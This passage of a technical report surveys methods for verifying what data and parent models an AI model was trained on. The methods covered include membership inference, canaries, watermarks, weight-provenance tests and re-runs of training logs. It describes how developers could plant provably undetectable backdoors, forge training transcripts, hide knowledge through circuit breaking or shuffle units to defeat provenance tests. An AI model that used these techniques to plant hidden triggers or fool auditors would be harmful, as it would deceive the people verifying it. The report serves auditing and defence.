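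That argument is weaker for real collections of text, because they contain many near-copies. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a design for cryptographic proofs of unlearning, points out that a duplicate of the removed item produces almost the same gradient and can take its place without looking odd. A developer could hide a widely reprinted news article by substituting one of the reprints. Whether the claim of absence would then be false depends on whether it covers the reprints or only the removed copy.

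### What survives of the original claim

None of these replies makes the weights alone evidence that nothing restricted was used in training. Baluta examined one step at a time and notes that even if a step has no substitute, a completely different path could still lead to the same final weights. A verifier who receives only a finished model still cannot conclude that it was trained on permitted data just because a permitted dataset could have produced it.

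If the verifier accepts some error, a matching transcript does not formally prove that the developer left an item out. But if every step can be repeated to within the usual rounding error, the known forging methods are unlikely to have produced the transcript, at least where forging would have required replacing whole batches. Suliman and colleagues consider this adequate evidence of which data a developer used, if the verifier has measured the usual error carefully.

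They also require the transcript to begin with random weights. Otherwise it could omit an earlier phase of training on restricted data, and the verifier would find no forged batches because the rest of the transcript would be genuine.

### Triggers that no efficient test will find

A buyer may also want to know that a model has no backdoor, which makes the model give an answer chosen by whoever planted it when the input contains a secret change. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, such as adding a few cents to the requested amount. The bank's ordinary accuracy tests would almost certainly not include such an application.

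They proved two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see. In the first, the tester can run the model on as many inputs as they like but cannot look inside it. A developer can then add a trigger to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no efficient test will distinguish the altered model from the original. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. A tester who could read the weights might notice the added mechanism but still could not find an input that activates it.

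In the second, the tester sees all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether there is a trigger. This proof covers only two types of simple network, both with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that a group of mutually connected points is hard to find when hidden in a large random graph. The developer uses the agreed training program and data, and rigs only the random numbers. Showing those numbers to the tester afterwards doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones.

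A test is "efficient" here if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the trigger. The assumptions are also unproven, though cryptographers widely rely on them.

If its assumptions hold, the second result rules out an efficient general test that examines any finished model and certifies that it has no trigger, because such a test would almost never detect a trigger of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Developers of modern networks normally train the random starting weights, and the paper leaves open whether such a trigger would survive that training. The result therefore does not show that a large language model can contain a trigger that is invisible to someone with its weights. It also does not cover restricted training data or a restricted parent model, which may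 leave other kinds of traces.

Whether a defender can find a trigger also depends on how the developer planted it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied triggers that reach a model only through the labels of its training examples (the answers it learns to give). If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training on a similar set of labelled examples and learn to recognise it as well, so a trigger too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way. This held in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, where the defender could reconstruct every trigger that worked for the attacker.

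This helps someone who already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger exists has no such examples, and Kaneko makes no claim about detecting one. The result also does not cover triggers that a developer plants by rigging random numbers, editing weights directly or designing special training inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a buyer can sometimes weaken or remove a trigger without finding out whether the model had one. The methods only need to query the model, but they work only if the correct answers to the task have a suitable mathematical structure. This could make a suspect model safer to use, but it would not help a verifier who has to certify that the original model was clean.

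### Control over the training run

If the verifier cannot settle a claim of absence from the weights, it needs some control over the run that produces them. Making the developer commit to its dataset before training prevents it from replacing items afterwards, but is not enough by itself. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could train in secret on restricted data, work out permitted substitutes, commit to those, and then present the forged transcript as a fresh run.

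A cryptographic proof that the developer calculated every step correctly does not prevent this either. In the toy example, the batch {3, 5} does move the weight from 0 to 0.4, so the proof would be valid even though the developer chose that batch deceptively.

The verifier can prevent that choice by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a random number that nobody knows until the developer has committed to the dataset. A secret earlier run would then have started from different weights, so its checkpoints would be useless for the official transcript. The developer would have to train again on the committed data. Some schemes for checking training logs derive the random number from the committed data instead.

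Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together. In a simple two-party version, the developer and the verifier each choose a secret number and publish its hash. They then reveal the numbers and add them, keeping only a fixed number of digits. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one of them chose at random.

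Using public randomness to determine the batches also greatly reduces the number available to a forger. From 1,023 permitted examples, a developer who chooses the batches can search about 3.3 × 10²³ different batches of ten for a good substitute. With public randomness, Wang and colleagues calculate that there are only about a hundred batches in each pass through the data. Near-copies of the removed item remain a problem, because they will still turn up in some batch. Wang and colleagues propose flagging examples whose gradients are too similar to that of the removed item, but leave open what a developer should do with them.

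A record made during the run makes forging harder still. If the developer has to publish a hash of each checkpoint and batch as training proceeds, it must find any substitutes before the next hashes are due. In the method that Thudi and colleagues used, each forged step requires trying many candidate batches, and each try takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With 400 candidates per step, hiding one example over 20 passes through the data takes 8,000 extra steps, which a large developer could easily run. Hiding restricted data that appears in every batch would take 400 times as much computing as the training itself. Some search methods need less computing, but the deadline still makes a large collection much harder to hide than a single document.

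All these measures work best when the customer specifies the training program and the developer only supplies the computing power. If the developer also designs the program, it could hide something in the design, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that problem open. The measures also have to be in place before training starts, because a developer that did not commit to its data or use outside randomness can only fix this by training the model again.

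## Experiments in searching datasets and testing finished models

To check a model that already exists, a verifier has to use the dataset, the finished model, or both, depending on what the developer can still provide.

### Matching documents against a list

A verifier who has the dataset can hash every document and look up each hash in a list of restricted ones. This is quick and almost never raises a false alarm. But it misses any copy that differs by even a comma and, as with LAION's cleaned image dataset, any restricted item that isn't on the list.

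Near-duplicate search finds copies with small changes. A program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs across the two. If two articles have 400 distinct runs each and share 300, they have 500 distinct runs in total, so s is 300/500, or 0.6.

Comparing a billion documents with a million restricted ones would take 10¹⁵ comparisons, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. They hash all the runs in a document and keep only the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals s. A program might repeat this with 100 different hash functions, sort the results into 20 groups of five, and look closely at two documents only if all five values agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

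1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The search finds more than 99.9% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, about 47% at 0.5, and about 5% at 0.3. It therefore catches a lightly edited reprint but misses most paraphrases, as well as translations, which share no runs with the original. It can also miss a page of a novel pasted into a long forum thread, because most of the text in the two documents differs. Looser settings catch more of these cases but also return more unrelated pairs.

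### Filters for a whole topic

If the restriction covers a topic, no list of documents can be complete, so the verifier needs a filter that detects the topic. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one for biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless enough to study. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the topic, kept 6,178 terms, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The filter flagged 8.4% of about 410 million web documents, or some 34 million.

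On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the topic. Only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the topic, depending on the test set. Those false alarms matter to a developer who wants to keep useful text, but the missed 2% matters more for a claim that a dataset contains nothing on the topic. At that rate, filtering a dataset with a million documents on the topic would leave 20,000 of them in place.

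The true miss rate may well be higher. Most of the relevant test documents were scientific papers like those that had supplied the terms, or a model's rewrites of such papers as lectures, exams and articles. The test set also included ordinary web pages, but O'Brien and colleagues took these from pages the list had already flagged, so the test could not measure how often the list misses a web page that discusses the topic in plain words.

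To reduce false alarms, they added a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. The combined filter removed 2% of the documents for the last phase of training at a threshold of 0.5, and 5% at 0.0105. A developer could use either threshold and truthfully say that the filter found nothing more to remove, so the prover and the verifier have to agree on the threshold beforehand.

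The computing needed for filtering is not much of an obstacle. Filtering the whole dataset took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, and building and running the filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six types of filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured most of them by F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents found with the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and is 1 for a perfect filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

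Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents from real training data, so they used language models to write the test documents. They then filtered real data and trained new models on it. The small model worked well as a filter on its own. But when they combined it with the top-scoring model in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

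A filter's test score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a dataset unlike the test documents. A verifier could get a better estimate by adding a few hundred known restricted documents to a copy of the dataset, some of them rewritten as forum posts or lecture notes, and measuring the share that the filter finds. The verifier could then use that share as the sensitivity in the sampling formula, at least for restricted documents that resemble the added ones.

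### What a model's ignorance shows

A verifier who has only the model can test it with questions on the restricted topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, so they knew what each model was trained on. They tested the models on the topic in two ways. One test showed the model four answers together and had it choose one. The other calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

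| Training data | Topic, choosing from four | Topic, one answer at a time | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered with the term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filtered with the list and the classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The first kind of test suggests that the filtered models had learned something about the topic, but the second suggests that they had learned nothing. Part of the difference may come from clues in the answer choices. In the public test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, but some clues probably remain. The filtered models may also have worked out some answers from permitted biology, or from documents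 that the filter missed.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again score 25%, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. Removing individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medicine as the unwanted topic and reported that models with 1.8 billion weights needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine.

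A developer can hide what a model has learned, so a low score does not show that the developer left the topic out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles how a model processes a chosen topic. The model then did about as badly on the questions as the models trained on filtered data.

Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text distinguished the two kinds of model. The hidden knowledge quickly returned, but the filtered models still did no better on the topic. The filtered models also resisted relearning the longest when the researchers trained them on the restricted papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). A verifier who can retrain a copy of the weights therefore has a much better test than a quiz. This test might still miss knowledge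 hidden more cleverly, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that stronger attacks than theirs might extract more.

Even this test covers a topic rather than a particular document. A model trained on one restricted paper among 400 million documents may answer no better than a model trained without it. Detecting a single document requires a more sensitive measurement.

### Membership inference

Membership inference usually starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, and averages the results. The loss is about 3.0 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20, and about 2.3 if the probability is 1 in 10. Training on a text lowers its loss, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

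But a text full of stock phrases has a low loss in any model, because it is easy to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compare the suspect model with a reference model. If only the suspect model predicts the text well, it has probably memorised the text.

To turn this into evidence, an accuser has to reject the null hypothesis that the developer trained the model without the text. Zhang and colleagues define it by imagining that the developer collected the dataset with the text in it and removed the text just before training. The false-positive rate is then

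FPR = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S]

where x is the text, f is a model trained without it, T is the statistic, such as the loss, and S is the range of values that the accuser treats as proof. The probability is over many possible training runs, so measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which outsiders cannot do.

Accusers have tried to avoid this by testing texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training data ended. Those articles mention later events, and the model may predict their text worse for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date removes most of this difference. But the developer may have collected the newspaper's articles a year before the cut-off, in which case none of the tested articles could have been in the training data.

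Authors could instead compare how well a model predicts a published book and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary case to show why this fails, in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the novels would still predict the published version better, because its training data includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

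Researchers who train the models themselves can measure the error rates. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. They used 128 reference models for most attacks. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text the model wasn't trained on. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

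For models trained on each text once, which is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the texts easier to detect, and one model's AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes through the data. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 287 had not been in that model's training data.

Newer tests do better on models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets. On one of them, the test caught 19.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That is more than twice as many as the best earlier method caught. But if a verifier thought a text was 50% likely to be in the data, a negative result would only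 lower that to 45%.

Negative results are more informative for large collections. Suppose the same test checks 1,000 restricted articles. It should flag about 198 if the developer used all of them and about 10 if it used none, so a result near 10 is good evidence that the developer didn't use the whole collection. But if the developer used only 30 of the articles, the test should flag about 16, which is hard to distinguish from 10.

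A developer who wants to prove that a text is absent can make such results more useful by training comparable models *with* the text, perhaps at a smaller scale. The verifier mainly needs these models, to measure how often the test would miss the text, whereas an accuser needs models trained *without* it. The verifier then has to assume that the miss rate carries over to the real model, which is risky because Hayes and colleagues got irregular results for models of different sizes.

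### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues describe three methods that can prove presence without retraining the model. The first uses canaries, which are random strings that a publisher plants in its texts. A newspaper might draw a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the code of a web page. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper calculates the model's loss on the real number and on many others it could have drawn, and ranks them. If the model never saw the page, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it ranks among the best k of N candidates is therefore at most

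k / N

If the newspaper's number comes first out of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.1%. This works because the newspaper knows exactly how it chose the number and nobody is likely to quote a meaningless number elsewhere.

The second method watermarks text through its choice of words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green words, where about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green words, and researchers have detected that preference when only 5% of the training text had the watermark.

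Watermarks have since become less intrusive. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made small edits to text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occurred together more often. In tests on four models and three datasets, they could detect the watermark from a fine-tuned model's output alone, with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. Detection still worked when watermarked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data.

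A developer might try to remove planted marks, or canaries, by rewording everything before training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested canaries that steer a model towards particular topics when it answers certain questions. Over 36,000 trials, the AUC stayed above 0.86 even with full paraphrasing, because the reworded text kept the same topics.

The third method is extraction, in which the accuser gets the model to recite the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance that this happens by accident as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A 50-token passage with only two plausible choices for each token would have about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, so the chance of an accidental match in 100 prompts would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The estimate assumes that the continuations are about equally likely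 for a model that never saw the passage. This assumption can fail when related text remains in the data, as in the experiments where models recited passages that researchers had filtered out.

With all three methods, a negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Canaries and watermarks can't be used to test for a book published before anyone thought of planting them. Developers may also strip out hidden strings when they routinely clean web pages. If a model was trained on a string once and retained no trace of it, the string will rank in the middle, as it would if the model had never been trained on it.

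Extraction misses even more training text. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 training texts that their membership test had correctly placed in its top 1,000. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with a 90% chance of success, so they could not practically extract any.

The verifier can measure the sensitivity of the first two methods with controls. Before training, it could plant canaries in permitted documents that the developer will certainly use. If it later detects 95 of 100 controls but none of the canaries in restricted documents, that is evidence that the developer did not train on those documents, provided that both kinds of canary would have appeared equally often in the data. The developer must not be able to tell which canaries are controls, since it could then keep those and remove the rest. The verifier must also be involved before training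 begins, as it must be for the random numbers that prevent forging.

### Comparing the weights of two models

It is much easier to test whether one model started as a copy of another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Shuffling thousands of them, along with their connections, would not change the model's behavior. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up in which position, and further training normally leaves the units where they are.

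The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the second model is a descendant of the first, each unit pairs with the one in the same position. If the two started from independent random weights, the pairing is random. The tester uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the order of the pairs matches, then converts it into a p-value, the chance of a match this strong between unrelated models. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

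Computing this p-value requires no retraining, unlike estimating the false-positive rate in membership inference. The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used, because training treats all the units in a layer alike.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. In all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the amount used for its parent. If the 69 pairs were independent, the miss rate would be below about 4% with 95% confidence. But many pairs share a parent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

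Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units, which does not affect its performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs up the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of measurements from inside each layer. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. The test distinguished all related pairs of models from unrelated ones, and it also works on models of different designs. For example, it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 the developer had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2.

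The researchers also tried to fool the second test by replacing one layer of a descendant model at a time with a layer twice as wide, retrained from scratch. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 attempts. However, its error rate has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers cannot list every way to disguise a model without changing its behaviour.

A high p-value from these tests is therefore fairly good evidence that a model did not start from a particular parent's weights, if the developer made no special effort to hide the connection. To support the claim that the model had no restricted parent, the verifier would have to repeat the comparison for every restricted model. Many of those are secret, so their owners would have to run the test themselves or lend out the weights.

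### Using the order of the training data

The developer of a suspected parent model can also test whether another model derives from it without seeing that model's weights. A language model predicts texts from late in its training slightly better than texts from early on, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to identify derived models. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the parent's training texts, then calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the parent was trained on the texts.

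Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's predictions cannot depend on that order. This gives an exact false-positive rate, again without retraining. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the number of texts makes up for it. For a correlation r over n texts, the distance from zero in standard deviations is roughly

r × √n

When r is 0.01, 10,000 texts give a distance of 1, which could easily occur by chance. A million texts give a distance of 10, which would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻²³.

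Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 models descended from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A verifier who required a p-value that low would have missed those six, about 15% of the descendants. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text, so escaping detection this way would have left their makers with much worse models.

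The test also exposed a false statement about training data. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, says that its developers trained it on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A verifier could use the same method to check which of several recorded datasets a developer had used, if the records include the order of the data.

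That requirement is the main drawback, because few companies will publish their ordered training data, partly for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of some harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. With fewer texts, the test has less power, so a negative result is less informative.

### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also train a model on a restricted model's answers, a method known as distillation, without having the restricted model's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent because it started from its own random weights. Their tests could therefore confirm that a model was not built from another model's weights, even if a restricted model wrote all of its training data. The descendants that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested also all started from a parent's weights, so their results do not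 show whether a trace of the training order would survive distillation.

If the verifier has the dataset, it can search that for the restricted model's text instead. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two ways to test whether a text came from a given model. One compares phrases in the text with the model's ordered training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens of text to be reliable. The other repeats the last part of the suspected source model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model predicts the text unusually well compared with the retrained version. In small experiments, the second test worked with 320 tokens of text, but it failed if the source model had been fine-tuned on even 1% as much data as it was originally trained on.

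Watermarks in the restricted model's answers would make the search easier. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models will mark their text, and that several other major providers are doing the same to comply with the EU's AI Act. With Anthropic's key, someone could scan a training dataset for Claude's writing. If the watermark's preference for certain words is strong enough, it might also carry over into a model trained on that writing, as it does with watermarked datasets, though the announcement doesn't claim this.

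A dataset could contain model-written text even if a scan finds no watermark. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its method cannot confirm that a person wrote a text or recognise text from another company's model, and that it works poorly on short samples. The watermark is also weaker in factual passages, where there is less choice of words. Answers that a developer collected before the change have no watermark, and rewording later ones with a second model would probably remove most of the watermark.

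## Experiments with training logs and partial re-runs

Most tests on a finished model look for traces of its training data, and a restricted text may leave none that anyone can detect. If the developer kept a training transcript, the verifier can instead load a saved checkpoint, repeat some of the recorded steps, and see whether they produce the next recorded checkpoint. Researchers have built several systems on this idea. They differ in how much of the run they check, how they handle small differences between computers, and whom the verifier has to trust.

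### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-runs as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the final weights does not have the checkpoints that led to them. The researchers wanted faking convincing checkpoints to take at least as much computing as honest training.

The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed examples up to the next checkpoint, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the segment passes. To save work, the verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, choosing a fixed number from each pass through the data.

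The tolerance allows for rounding differences between honest runs. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on a small image network trained for 200 passes through 50,000 pictures. On their scale, 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the result was 0.955 away from the original, nearly as far as an unrelated model. Turning on the software's deterministic mode reduced this only to 0.569. When they repeated single steps, each from the recorded weights, the error was 0.001.

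Even a verifier with unlimited computing power can't just repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, because small errors build up. It has to restart from recorded checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the training data, as many developers do anyway, kept the error well below 1.

The verifier also has to check where the run began. If the developer says the starting weights were random, a statistical test can compare them with the distribution the developer named. In the experiments, the test detected that the weights were no longer freshly initialized once one network had trained for about seven steps and another for a single step. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning, and so on back to random weights. This chain could in principle support a claim that a model has no restricted parent.

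Other researchers soon found ways to forge the records. Choi and colleagues describe two. A forger can pick starting weights that look random but are already close to the final ones, or add faint noise to the training examples so that each step moves the weights in a direction the forger chooses. According to *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), nobody had yet fixed this weakness in the schemes that rely on re-runs.

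A developer who falsely claims that a model was trained without restricted data may also be willing to spend more on forgery than a thief who falsely claims to own a model. The thief wants to avoid the cost of training, so a forgery that costs more than training is no use. The developer has already paid for training and may be willing to pay again for a false record.

### Getting re-runs to match exactly

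Many schemes compare only the weights at the end of a segment. *OVIG* (2026) points out that a generous tolerance is easier to exploit when segments are long. It compares gradients instead, while still allowing for the differences that arise between types of processor in honest training.

Other groups have tried to remove the noise altogether. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at a higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results. The trainer also shared some of its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different processor would round the same way. Re-runs then matched exactly across three types of Nvidia processor, for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

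The company Gensyn has since done this for a larger model and a wider range of machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training steps anyone can repeat, bit for bit, on Nvidia graphics processors, ordinary PC processors, ARM processors and Apple's chips. Fixing the order of additions was not enough, because some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and each manufacturer's random number generator produces different numbers from the same seed. Gensyn's software makes all machines follow the same conventions, which slows them down somewhat. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many processors are used.

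When training can be reproduced exactly, a single undeclared document in a batch will almost always make the re-run of that step fail to match, so detection depends on how many steps are checked. Since no ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, Gensyn has published the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and invites many people to check individual steps. Someone would have to coordinate these volunteers, because if they picked steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked.

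A fully checked run of this kind would be nearly the best possible evidence for a claim about training data, because anyone could search the published dataset and confirm that it produced the model. However, few commercial developers will publish that much.

### Tying the run to one dataset

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal than proof-of-learning. They call a protocol a valid Proof-of-Training-Data if it meets two conditions:

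- If the developer reports the true dataset, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, however the developer made the false record, as long as the computation was feasible at all.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The researchers offer a set of tests but don't claim that these meet the definition. They concede that a verifier who does much less work than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items.

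Their first tool takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the documents.

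Changing one comma in one document gives a different seed, different starting weights and a completely different document order. This blocks both forgeries that defeated proof-of-learning. The forger can't choose convenient starting weights, and can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction without knowing what the weights will be when that example comes up. The seed also determines which documents the developer holds out for validation, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

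The second tool checks that the checkpoints really came from training on the declared documents. It relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts a text better just after training on it. The researchers define the memorization of a document d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation documents − loss on d

If the average validation loss is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, the memorization is 0.15.

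The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the 18,000-step run into 18 segments. On average, the model's memorization of a segment's documents was highest at the checkpoint at the end of that segment and then faded. They found the same pattern in other models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in the larger models, and in the smallest it became faint towards the end of training.

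To test a segment, the verifier takes about 1% of its documents and measures how much the model's memorization of each one rose between the checkpoints before and after the segment. It then counts how many of these rises exceed the median rise for documents from the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed it. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

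This exposed several kinds of false record. In one, the attacker joined the first half of one run to the second half of another to hide what the second model had learned before the join. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier documents. The attacker could smooth out the jump by inserting averages of the two sets of weights as extra checkpoints, but nobody had trained those averages on the declared documents, so they failed the memorization test. A related test could detect when the developer had secretly skipped 5% of the documents in a segment.

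Checking the seed and running these tests takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The tests need about four loss calculations for every hundred documents, and each takes about a third of the computing needed to train on a document. Re-running one of the 18 segments adds another 5.6%, and the verifier needs hardware that can do it. For very large models, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run the segment instead, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check.

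### Data that the developer does not declare

A developer can declare a genuine dataset and leave out other data it used, as in the example from *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. The memorization test cannot detect this, because the verifier needs a document to measure how well the model memorized it, and a dishonest developer will not hand over the documents it is hiding. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding undeclared data to a single segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of code. In both cases, the declared documents looked the same as they would in an honest run.

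Re-running the segment revealed the additions. The verifier trained only on the declared documents, and the resulting weights were clearly further from the recorded checkpoint than hardware noise could explain. The extra data had also moved the weights unusually far in that segment, which gave the verifier a hint about where to look.

These were large additions, though. A segment contains about 490 million tokens, so even 5% is about 25 million, or roughly 190 novels of 100,000 words each. The researchers write that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They conclude that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

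A developer might also hide the unusual movement of the weights by temporarily using a smaller step size than it reports. The verifier would then have to choose segments at random. If the developer had added data to only one of the 18 segments, re-running two of them would catch it 11% of the time and use 11% as much compute as the original training. If the developer had added data to every segment, re-running one could be enough to catch it.

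### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma designed their system mainly to help researchers trust each other's published results, but it also addresses undeclared data more directly. It records every update instead of a checkpoint every thousand steps.

A small checking program runs alongside the training software. For each update, it records short fingerprints (hashes) of the weights before and after, the batch of data, and the optimizer state, which is the running averages the training software uses to adjust its steps. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a digital signature. The program uses each signing key only once, so nobody can later change or remove a record without breaking the chain. An unrecorded update would also be detectable, because the weights after one recorded update have to match the weights before the next. A developer who wants to train on undeclared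 data therefore has to hide it inside a recorded update.

After each update, the program derives a random number from the record. Depending on that number, in 1% of cases the program immediately repeats the update using only the declared data and compares the results. The developer has already committed to its own result by then and cannot know in advance which updates the program will repeat. Because the re-runs happen during training, on the developer's machines, the developer does not have to store a full checkpoint for every update. The verifier only has to check the chain of records, which an ordinary computer can do.

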